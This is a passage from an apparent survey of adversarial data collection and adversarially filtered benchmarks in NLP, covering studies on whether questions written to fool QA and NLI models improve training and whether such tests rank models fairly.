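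Models trained on questions written against stronger adversaries did worse on ordinary questions. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points on SQuAD when trained on questions written against BiDAF and 10.7 when trained on those written against RoBERTa, and BERT's scores fell in the same way. A hand analysis of 100 questions from each set suggests that models trained only on the adversarial sets get little practice at the easy lookups that make up much of an ordinary test. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions in SQuAD, 42% in Natural Questions, and 8% in the BiDAF set.

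DROP is not a fully independent test of transfer, because its writers had also worked against a BiDAF model. About 60% of the DROP sample requires comparison, as does 11% of the BiDAF set, against 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set. This overlap probably explains why the BiDAF questions helped most. The paper's introduction gives the gain on DROP as more than 20 F1 points for both BERT and RoBERTa, but its results give 21.7 for BERT and 16.0 for RoBERTa.

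The loss on ordinary questions disappeared when the model was also trained on many of them. Trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions plus 10,000 written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 86.5 on SQuAD and 45.9 on test questions written against RoBERTa. Trained on SQuAD alone, it scored 86.3 and 26.7. The extra questions therefore barely changed the SQuAD score. The experiment had no control with 10,000 additional ordinary questions.

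Another weakness of the study is that the ordinary questions were about four years old. Different workers had written them, under different instructions and quality checks. Any of these factors could account for part of the differences.

### Assigning writers at random

Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning workers at random to write with or without a model. Each worker saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions about it. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the slightly more accurate pre-trained model ELECTRA, and a third had no model. All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. The adversarial groups could earn another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study involved 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

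The researchers then built three training sets for each adversary, BERT and ELECTRA, matched passage by passage. If k of the five questions on a passage had fooled the adversary, the first set got those k questions, the second got k chosen at random from the same five, and the third got k from the group that wrote without a model. Each BERT set had about 11,300 questions, and each ELECTRA set about 14,600. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

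On the three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored higher when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary ones. Exact match rose from 40.0 to 46.3 on the BiDAF test, from 20.0 to 30.2 on the BERT test and from 12.8 to 21.9 on the RoBERTa test. Other models benefited less consistently. BERT gained about two points on the RoBERTa test but lost five on the BiDAF test, and ELECTRA gained nothing from questions written against ELECTRA.

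For out-of-domain tests, they used twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on whether question-answering models generalise. These cover news, trivia, biomedical papers and school textbooks, among other sources. BERT trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on nine of the twelve than BERT trained on adversarial ones, and by more than ten exact-match points on six of those. On the biomedical set, for instance, it scored 35.1 against 23.5. Averaging the exact-match scores over all twelve tests, with each test counted equally, gives:

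| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, mixed | RoBERTa, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Random, from the same writers | 30.2 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Written without a model | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 47.7 |

In the mixed columns, the model also trained on the 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions that were used to train the adversaries. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 with those questions alone. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its average by more than four points, while adding ordinary questions raised it by about one, so mixing doesn't always cancel the harm. The mixture in *Beat the AI* had nearly nine ordinary questions for each adversarial one, while this mixture had only two. The published ELECTRA scores for the mixed sets are best ignored, because for the questions that fooled BERT they match BERT's own scores to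 within 0.1 points on eleven of the twelve tests, which looks like a copying error.

DROP was again an exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on ordinary questions, 34.1 with the questions that fooled BERT and 38.1 with the random ones.

### Why the successful questions taught less

In the BERT experiment, all three models did better on all twelve out-of-domain tests when trained on the random set than on the set of successful questions. On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa did about equally well with either set. Kaushik and colleagues infer that the process of writing against a model matters more than whether a question fools it.

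The two training sets were fairly similar. The BERT set has 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, which means that an average of 3.3 of the five questions on each of these passages had fooled BERT. In a random draw from the same five, about two thirds of the questions, or somewhat more, must also have fooled it. Replacing at most a third of the training set with questions that had not fooled BERT raised BERT's out-of-domain average by nearly seven points and RoBERTa's by nearly five.

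One likely reason is that the successful questions are a narrow selection. In the development sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 random adversarial questions and 50 successful ones. Across the same three sets, questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who noticed this had a reason to stop asking for them. Selecting only the successes skewed the mix further. A model trained on the successful questions therefore gets few examples of a type of question that is common elsewhere.

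Wrong answers may be another reason. If a worker highlights the wrong answer and BERT gives the right one, the question still counts as fooling the model. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded all the work of anyone with too many errors. In ANLI, checkers reviewed every apparent success and failed to confirm about half of them in the later rounds. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how often wrong answers were counted as successes in their data. Some workers also ignored the instructions and asked about the text itself, such as asking for a number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Validation removed most of these questions but not all.

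Nie and colleagues had found the opposite for ANLI, but they had checkers review every error, and they measured usefulness on test sets made up entirely of verified errors. The closest equivalent in the question-answering study was a test of questions that fooled BERT. RoBERTa also did best on that test after training on successful questions, though only by 49.2 to 48.0.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

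The randomized study had only one round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that adversarial data helps only after many rounds, because writers try new kinds of examples against each new model. Twenty rounds on the scale of ANLI would have been far too expensive, so they shrank the task to NLI with two labels, entailed or not entailed, and only ten premises, each a paragraph from a book on Project Gutenberg.

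They collected data in three ways, in parallel and at the same time of day:

- With no model, workers simply wrote hypotheses.
- With a static model, workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, which stayed the same throughout.
- With a dynamic model, workers started against that same RoBERTa, but the researchers continued its training after each round on all the data collected so far. This is DADC.

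Each method produced 550 hypotheses a round, or 11,000 over the 20 rounds, and each worker could work on only one method. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and only hypotheses with strong agreement went into the data. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the dynamic model fooled it by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts.

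The main test was a set of 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of them and five other specialists wrote the rest, all without using a model. After 21 hypotheses with doubtful labels were removed, people labeled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

Data written without a model gave the best results through the first four rounds. Its benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. At the end, RoBERTa trained on the dynamic data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on data written without a model, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. The dynamic data's leads over the static data and the data written without a model were both statistically significant. The static data also beat the data written without a model.

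An ALBERT model, which had played no part in the collection, showed the same order with smaller gaps. The table gives its accuracy on the expert test together with some properties of the data:

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified hypotheses | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| ALBERT's accuracy after training (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Average length (words) | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
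| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailed, among hypotheses that reuse over 90% of their words from the premise (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

For ALBERT, the dynamic data reduced errors by about 16% compared with data collected without a model, so part of RoBERTa's 26% reduction was probably specific to the model that workers had been trying to fool. The hypotheses in the adversarial data contain fewer clues to the label, but a model that sees only the hypothesis can still guess the label almost 70% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common label.

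A dynamic adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value, since a few adversarial examples improved the model more than many ordinary ones. This holds only after the gains from ordinary data have levelled off.

The training data and the main test use the same ten paragraphs, with about 700 training examples for each, so the main result only shows how well the models handle new statements about familiar texts. To check whether the models had learned something more general, the researchers also tested them on HANS and on the half of MultiNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text. All three final models scored about the same as one another and as the RoBERTa model they had started from. Twenty rounds of DADC had therefore improved the model on the ten paragraphs, but these tests showed no broader improvement at NLI.

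Wallace and colleagues assume that results from ten paragraphs would hold for many. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their design cannot test it. Workers who write 70 times as much about each passage as they otherwise would may run out of ideas in ways that workers on a broad collection would not. Matching the experiment's conditions on a broad collection would be very expensive, since at about 700 examples a paragraph, a dataset the size of ANLI would cover only about 235 paragraphs.

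The expert test is also not fully independent of ANLI. Its writers were not trying to fool a model, but they loosely followed the categories of reasoning that Williams and colleagues devised to describe ANLI, so the test may favour the kind of example that adversarial writing produces.

### Machine-written adversarial questions

If the expense of adversarial data is the obstacle, a generator trained on a small amount of it might produce more. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, built such a system from the 30,000 training questions of *Beat the AI*, which they call AdversarialQA. It works in four steps:

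1. Take a passage from SQuAD or elsewhere in Wikipedia.
2. Use a model to mark spans of the passage that could be answers.
3. Give each span to BART, a text-generating model that they trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and AdversarialQA, and have it write a question with that answer.
4. Have six question-answering models answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, keep it. If not, but at least two agree on another answer, use theirs. Otherwise, throw the question out.

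They trained RoBERTa first on the synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones. To measure robustness directly, they ran a randomized trial in which each crowd worker tried to fool one of four models without knowing which. The table shows F1 on the three adversarial tests and the average share of a worker's questions that fooled the model.

| Training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Workers fooled it (%) |
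|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| The above and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6 |
| The above and 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| The above and 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

Training on human-written adversarial questions doubled RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa test, but workers who were free to try anything still fooled the resulting model almost as often as before. A high score on an earlier adversarial test is therefore weak evidence that people will find a model hard to fool now. Training on synthetic questions halved the fooling rate and raised F1 on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 points.

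It is less clear that these gains came from the adversarial source of the questions. The final comparison lacks a model trained on as many synthetic questions from a generator that had seen only ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment that comes closer to this, the researchers trained one BART on 10,000 SQuAD questions and another on the 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, had each generate about 87,600 questions, and trained a RoBERTa on each set alone. The RoBERTa trained on the adversarial generator's questions scored an F1 of 43.8 on the BERT test and 32.5 on the RoBERTa test, against 32.3 and 22.3 for the other, but on SQuAD it scored 80.4 against 82.6. Human-written adversarial questions also brought a large gain on adversarial tests and a small loss on ordinary ones.

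The name "synthetic adversarial" is also slightly misleading. The generator imitates the style of questions that people wrote to fool a model, but the last step of the pipeline filters out many that would fool one, keeping mainly those that existing models answer as intended.

### Helping people to write

By 2022, fooling the best question-answering models took a lot of work. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their experience as annotators in a Dynabench competition. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. Working alone, an annotator needed more than 25 minutes for each question that fooled the model, and working in groups took even more time per person. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use for real applications.

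Some of their successes also exploited the scoring. The platform accepted any model answer that shared enough words with the correct one, so when they asked what a film producer was working on, the model got credit for naming a film even though the correct answer was its sequel. Romero Diaz and colleagues learned to ask for the "full location" of a plot, because the model tended to give short answers and would omit enough words to be marked wrong. Training on such questions teaches a model to give longer answers, which may or may not make it better.

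*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tried to reduce the work of writing questions by giving workers an assistant, a BART model that suggests a question for the answer they have highlighted. Workers can use, edit or ignore the suggestion. The researchers compared twenty ways of collecting data, with and without an adversary and an assistant. They gathered 2,000 validated questions for each and trained ELECTRA on each set.

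The assistant saved annotators time. Without one, an adversarial question took a median of 61.5 seconds and fooled the adversary 1.86% of the time. With an assistant that was trained on AdversarialQA and also suggested answers, the median time fell to 38.5 seconds and the fooling rate rose to 5.63%. ELECTRA's F1 rose from 34.2 to 40.3 on the BERT test and from 26.9 to 30.7 on the RoBERTa test.

The abstract reports higher performance than plain adversarial collection on a variety of question-answering tasks. This holds for most settings on the tests written against BERT and RoBERTa, and for a few on SQuAD. But on the test written against BiDAF, training on unassisted adversarial questions gave an F1 of 53.0, while the fifteen kinds of assisted adversarial collection gave at most 51.8. On the MRQA datasets, the unassisted questions gave 58.8 and the assisted ones between 54.5 and 58.4. The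 questions that fooled the adversary most often were not the best training data either. The setting with the highest fooling rate, 9.53%, gave 35.5 on the BERT test and 55.5 on MRQA. In a setting without an adversary, where the assistant offered writers questions that the model was known to get wrong, the questions fooled the model more than twice as often as unassisted adversarial ones (4.02%), yet the MRQA score was 54.3.

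Larger generative models soon did more of the writing. Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, cite an NLI dataset that combined GPT-3's writing with human evaluation as an example of people and generative models working together. Models trained on it were more effective, but this example doesn't compare adversarial with ordinary writing.

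### Do the results conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Models trained on adversarial data usually did better on adversarial tests, both in question answering and in ANLI. On ordinary tests, mixing a small amount of adversarial data into a lot of ordinary data made little difference, while training on adversarial data alone usually hurt performance, and stronger adversaries made it worse. The twenty-round data made no difference on the general NLI tests. On this evidence, someone could reasonably favour adversarial data if they care most about robustness to people looking for errors, but not if they care about average performance.

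Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the randomized study's to the number of rounds, but their data suggest a somewhat different explanation. By the twentieth round, data written against a static model also beat data written without a model, so adversarial data can come out ahead without updating the model. Under every method, the number of examples per passage grew with the rounds. Without a model to beat, people writing the seven hundredth statement about a paragraph probably repeat what others have written. In the randomized study, each passage had only three or four training questions, which left ordinary writers plenty to ask, so the harm from skewed question types outweighed the benefit of extra variety. An experiment could test this by varying the number of passages and the number of rounds separately, but neither study did so.

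A harder result to reconcile is the baseline in *Models in the Loop*. It involved the same task, a single round and random assignment of workers, but ELECTRA scored 58.8 on MRQA after training on adversarial questions and 52.0 after training on ordinary ones. This contradicts Kaushik and colleagues directly. Several differences might explain it:

- The adversary was much stronger. Since only 1.86% of questions fooled it, about 98% of the adversarial set consists of failed attempts, which in the randomized study were the more useful kind.
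- Three people checked every question, so fewer wrong answers got through.
- The passages were longer, at 100 to 600 tokens, which may have left more room for varied questions.
- The training sets had 2,000 questions each, less than a fifth as many.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the advantage is larger with little training data because adversarial questions are more varied. The twenty-round experiment found the reverse, with ordinary data ahead while the datasets were small. Bartolo and colleagues' results table also doesn't show the spread across training runs, and with sets this small a difference of a few points could be noise. The first explanation fits best with the rest of the evidence, which suggests that trying to outwit a model helps, and that keeping only the successful attempts loses much of the benefit.

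If so, the fooling rate is a poor guide to how useful a question will be for training, a problem that would matter again when developers began choosing reinforcement-learning problems by how often a model fails them. The adversary also determines which skills the data teaches. BiDAF was bad at comparisons, so questions written to fool it helped with DROP, while questions written to fool BERT left out dates because BERT was good at them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, which would keep the mix of question types closer to that of an ordinary dataset. Editing had given the Dynabench sentiment team more varied sentences, but that doesn't show that a model trained on them generalises better.

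## Whether adversarially built tests compare models fairly (2021–2022)

Selecting examples that a model gets wrong can distort a test as well as a training set. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and model A's answers disagree with the answer key on 200 of them. A is wrong on 180 of these, and the key is wrong on the other 20. If a researcher makes a harder test from only those 200 questions, A scores 0% on it, and the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 2% to 10%.

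Other models' scores depend on how much their errors overlap with A's. The table gives their scores assuming that they all, like A, give the right answers to the 20 questions whose answer keys are wrong, and so lose those marks.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 200 that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B, with the same errors as A | 80% | 0% |
| B, with errors unrelated to A's | 80% | about 74% |
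| B, with no real errors in common with A | 80% | 90% |
| C, weaker, with errors unrelated to A's | 70% | about 64% |
| D, which avoids half of A's real errors and makes no new ones | 89% | 45% |

All three versions of B are exactly as accurate as A. Model D improves on A in every respect and beats C by 19 points on the full test, but C beats D by about 19 points on the filtered one. The 200 questions measure how many of A's errors another model avoids, but not how many new errors it makes, because the researcher removed the questions A answered correctly.

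### Filtering with eighteen models in turn

How much this matters in practice depends on how similar the errors of real models are. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 pre-trained models of 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and the newer DeBERTa, then among the strongest. The four datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQa. Nobody had used a model to select the examples in any of them.

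The researchers adapted AFLite, which deletes examples that simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings, so that it filtered only the evaluation data:

1. They fine-tuned an adversary model on a small part of the training data (10% for the NLI datasets, 5,000 examples for the others) and used it to compute embeddings.
2. They ran AFLite on the training examples. In each pass, the same classifiers also predicted the evaluation examples, and every evaluation example above the threshold was dropped, with no limit on the number.
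3. Separately, they fine-tuned all 18 models on the full training set and scored each one on the evaluation examples that were left.

Each of the 18 models was used as the adversary in turn, and the results are averages over several runs. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the evaluation set.

Filtering lowered nearly all scores, and stronger adversaries lowered them more. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. The drop was smaller on the two multiple-choice datasets. On three of the four datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because weak models follow simple rules of thumb. Filtering removes the questions the adversary answers correctly, so a weak adversary would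 leave in the questions that break those rules and a strong one would remove them.

When the filter and the evaluated model came from the same pre-trained model, the evaluated model also nearly always fell several places in the ranking. The two copies had been fine-tuned separately, so shared pre-training was enough to give them similar errors. Ranks exaggerate the size of this effect, because 12 of the 18 models scored within 2.3 points of one another on the full SNLI set, and a small change in score could move a model several places. But chance alone would have moved some of the models that shared the filter's pre-training up, and none rose.

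The rankings were also unstable for models that had no connection to the adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, filtering with a strong adversary left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, and their order changed a lot from one adversary to the next. On Cosmos QA, where full-set scores ranged from 41.6% to 87.6%, stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that models mostly guess, which would make any ranking noisy. Guessing probably explains much of the instability on the NLI datasets, but it doesn't explain why the adversary itself kept falling.

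The filter also tended to keep examples that people disagreed about, much like the wrong keys in the invented example. Five people had labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MultiNLI. The stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the surviving examples, while they agreed strongly about those deleted in the first pass. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the survivors were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that ambiguous examples can be useful if researchers collect more labels and ask models to predict how people's answers divide, but that accuracy against a single majority label is a bad way to score them.

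Phang and colleagues found less evidence about tests that people write. They trained 18 models on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, the question-answering data from *Beat the AI*. On ANLI's first round, about half of the models scored at chance. On the second and third rounds, most did. The largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-Large, the adversary for those rounds, scored well below chance. As with filtered tests, the adversary seems to have been at a disadvantage, but only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had ever served as adversaries for human writers, and neither was among the strongest. Phang and colleagues say they cannot draw strong conclusions about adversarial data collection from so few cases. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by its adversary's score.

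### Why HellaSwag's filter still came first

HellaSwag seems to be a counterexample to the claim that adversarially built tests put the model used to build them at a disadvantage. BERT-Large was used to select the wrong endings, yet it still did best on the finished test. Zellers and colleagues concluded that making the dataset adversarial for BERT seemed to have made it adversarial for every other model.

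Several differences from the AFLite experiments may explain why BERT-Large still ranked first on HellaSwag. It had already been well ahead of other models on SWAG, while many of the models that Phang and colleagues compared were almost tied. Zellers and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on HellaSwag's own training set, so BERT-Large could learn whatever patterns the filtering had left, whereas Phang and colleagues trained on unfiltered data. The later human checks also raised BERT's score, and GPT may have been at a disadvantage because it wrote the wrong endings. BERT-Large may still have been penalized for serving as the filter, so HellaSwag shows only that such a penalty need not change which model ranks first.

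### Bowman and Dahl's case against adversarial benchmarks

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) makes the most developed argument against using these methods to build tests. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, also co-authored the AFLite study, so the two critiques are not fully independent. Bowman and Dahl accept that the standard benchmarks were broken. In 2019, the organisers of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, had to leave out the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. By 2021, models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that remained, yet experts could easily find simple cases on which the top systems failed.

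Their objection is that selecting for model failure doesn't repair this. They use "adversarial filtering" for both automatic filtering and human writing against a model, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark is useful only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The test must therefore cover the full range of language and skills that the task involves.
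2. Selecting the adversary's failures removes whatever the adversary already does well, including skills that the task requires.
3. A new model can then top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary or merely by making different ones, since its new errors fall on questions that are no longer in the test.
4. This rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better".
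5. The other faults of benchmarks are unreliable labels, too few examples to detect small improvements, and a failure to penalise social bias. Selecting for model failure does not address their causes.

They conclude that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

The second premise has good support. In the randomized study of question answering, for instance, questions beginning with "when" were rarer among those that fooled BERT. The invented example of models C and D shows that the third premise is arithmetically possible, and the drop in same-family models' scores in the AFLite study shows that real models share enough errors for it to matter. The fourth premise is more speculative. Bowman and Dahl imagine a team that avoids the adversary's pre-training text so that its own model will make different mistakes, but they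 don't cite anyone who has done this.

The fifth premise is too strong, because hard examples increase statistical power. Bowman and Dahl themselves note that a reliable, difficult test needs only a few thousand examples to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% also removes one-twentieth of the errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. They estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on the optimistic assumptions that a label takes 45 seconds, writing an example takes a minute, and pay is $15 an hour. In the invented example, the 200 selected questions show which of A's errors a new model avoids as well as the full test does, with a fifth as many questions. Adversarial selection therefore increases statistical power but reduces coverage, and the concentration of doubtful labels cancels part of the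 gain in power.

Bowman and Dahl would rather have experts fill the gaps in crowdsourced data, pay workers a bonus for avoiding overused words, validate labels more thoroughly and add separate tests for bias. They still see a use for adversarial writing in occasional competitions, which would measure how hard it is to write valid examples that fool each of several systems. This is a fairer comparison than a fixed adversarial test because people search for every model's errors, not just one model's. Bartolo and colleagues' randomized trial of four question-answering models was a small competition of this kind.

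### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on adversarial tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Unless a model never makes a mistake, he argues, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and models similar enough to it will also do badly, whatever their ability. Such a test could be built for a person too. Annotators often disagree because a sentence has more than one reasonable reading, so even a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority label and would score 0% on a test made only of those cases. Bowman treats whether adversarial tests rank models correctly as a largely separate question.

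He found several papers that used ANLI scores in this way. One cited them to claim that language models ignore negation, and another to show that models find numerical reasoning difficult. Neither mentioned that people had written the examples to make a model fail. He thinks AFLite avoids the most direct version of this problem because its classifiers are weak, but that it can still distort absolute scores by an arbitrary amount.

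"Meaningless" goes a little too far for a model that was not the adversary. In the invented example, an equally accurate model with unrelated errors scores about 74%, so a near-chance score from a very different model would be evidence that the model shared many of A's weaknesses or was much weaker overall. Kiela and colleagues similarly took GPT-3's score on ANLI, barely above chance, as evidence that models were still far from human performance. The score suggests that GPT-3 handled such questions badly under the conditions of that test, but it doesn't show how large the gap was on ordinary text. ANLI also avoids Bowman's extreme case for people, because at least two people had to agree on each label.

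*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compares people and models directly by collecting their answers to the same questions and fitting a statistical model from educational testing. The chance that a test-taker with skill θ answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. A dataset's score, AdvScore, depends largely on how much more likely skilled people are than models to answer its questions correctly. AdvQA, which the researchers had built for the purpose, scored highest, at 0.31. Bamboogle, an older question set with a reputation for being adversarial, was easier for models than for people.

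Underclaiming also happens when readers apply an old result to newer systems. Bowman's main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, whose distracting sentences cut the F1 of the best SQuAD system they tested to 39. XLNet, a pre-trained model released in 2019, scored 69 on the same attack, halving the error, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Of ten papers analysing pre-trained models, sampled at random from a 2021 conference, none studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Bowman argues that understating what models can do loses researchers the trust of companies whose products they want to make less harmful, and leaves society less prepared for stronger systems. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the evaluation was designed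 to trick it or a model like it.

### Using several adversaries

If building a test against a single model biases the test against that model, one remedy is to use several models. Kiela and colleagues propose using a mix of the best current architectures, each trained from several random starting points. They note that the models tested on ANLI did not get dramatically different results, so the bias might not yet be a big problem.

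*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) provides some evidence that tests made hard for some models are also hard for others. Researchers made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two reference models both scored below 70% on each. Among the other models they tried, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini exceeded 70% on only four tasks, DeepSeek R1 on three, and the rest on none. However, they adjusted the difficulty of whole tasks, which is less likely to capture one model's quirks than selecting individual questions it gets wrong.

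*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, provides more direct evidence of remaining bias. A panel of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek helped select its grammar items. The researchers re-scored each family on only the items chosen without its panel member, using a correlation measure that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Meta's models gained 0.12, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. OpenAI's did not improve, and Google's gain of 0.022 was within the sampling noise. The effect persisted when the panel members themselves were left out, and xAI's panel member was not on the leaderboard, so the disadvantage extended to other models in the same family. The affected companies were not those with the highest-ranked models, but a panel of five families had clearly not removed the bias.

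This also weakens the simpler precaution of leaving the models used to build a test out of its final evaluation. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used five slightly smaller models to search for questions that elicit social bias, then excluded them from the final evaluation so that no evaluated model would be at a disadvantage. That works only if the evaluated models do not share the weaknesses of smaller models in the same families. Re-scoring on items chosen without each family, as *M-GATE* does, is a better check and takes little extra work once the panel's answers exist.

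Using several adversaries may also make the label problem worse, depending on how researchers combine them. If they keep only the questions that every adversary misses, wrong keys become more common, because good models all miss questions with wrong keys. In the invented example, A and a version of B with unrelated errors both miss about 53 questions, and 20 of those (38%) have wrong keys. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that an ensemble might reduce the unfairness to any one adversary, but not the oversampling of examples on which people disagree. An ensemble would also take much more compute to run.

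### Repeating the process

Another reply is that one round may be biased but many rounds will find every model's weaknesses in turn. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyzed mathematically whether repeated rounds lead to better models. Let D be the distribution of all the examples that matter and h_t the model trained in round t on data D_t. They assume that annotators find exactly the examples in D that h_t gets wrong. The next round's data, D_{t+1}, mixes the starting data with all the error sets so far. The final prediction is a vote among the models from all the rounds.

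If training were perfect, no two models would share an error, and a majority vote of three models would always be right. In practice, training leaves some error rate ε on whatever data it uses. Three rounds then reduce the vote's error to the order of ε², provided the starting data resemble D closely enough. For some problems, though, no number of further rounds is guaranteed to reduce it below ε²/8 (0.125% when ε is 10%), because later models can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. A more complicated design, which runs three rounds three times and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of annotation.

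These are worst cases, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 50 times on SNLI. They first removed the examples that a base classifier got wrong, so that zero error was achievable, and then gave more weight to each round's errors. Neither simulation reached zero error. However, the theory ignores sample size, and in a real project each round also adds examples, which can help even when the choice of examples no longer does. This may explain the apparent conflict with the twenty-round experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial data kept helping long after ordinary data had stopped.

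Shirali and colleagues show that wrong labels make repetition even less useful. If the share of randomly labelled examples is larger than ε, those examples soon make up a substantial part of the data. This happens because wrong keys make up a larger share of a model's errors as its real errors fall. In the invented test, that share is 10% for A, 18% for D, and would be 31% for a model that halved D's real errors again. Human checking like that used by Nie and colleagues for ANLI can slow this down, but the theory assumes no such checks.

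### Letting the target move

Kiela and colleagues also answer the complaint that scores mean little when a benchmark keeps changing. They point to machine translation, where researchers had long used new test sets in each annual competition and accepted that a score from 2016 was not comparable with one from 2014. This answer works well for comparisons within a year but less well for adversarial rounds. A platform that always puts the best current model in the loop puts that model at the greatest disadvantage in the newest round, whereas an ordinary new test set does not single out any competitor. Kiela and colleagues recommend scoring every model on all past rounds, which spreads the disadvantage among successive leaders, and adding a good static test, which brings back questions that the models in the loop could already answer.

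Tests that keep changing may still last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmark saturation, lists adversarial or dynamic collection among the features of the minority of benchmarks that have resisted saturation despite heavy use, and gives Dynabench as an example. It attributes this resistance to the difficulty models have in optimising for a distribution that keeps changing. This is a qualitative observation about a few benchmarks, and it concerns how long a test stays hard. A test that stays hard can still rank models by how little they resemble the adversary model used to build it.

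## How large language models passed these tests and developers reused them (2020–2026)

Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on a test's own training set before scoring it on HellaSwag, WinoGrande or ANLI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without this fine-tuning. It used few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples, and left the model's weights unchanged. A one-shot prompt has one example and a zero-shot prompt has none. Stronger models tested with few-shot prompts later matched people on HellaSwag. By then developers were also using the datasets to train models to follow instructions and to compare candidate pretraining data by the scores of small models trained on it.

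### Scores since GPT-3

The table shows accuracy in per cent. "About" marks figures calculated from other published numbers.

| Test | Model | Year | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 47.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| | ALUM | 2020 | Fine-tuned | 85.6 |
| | GPT-3 | 2020 | Few-shot | 79.3 |
| | GPT-4 base | 2023 | Ten examples | 95.3 |
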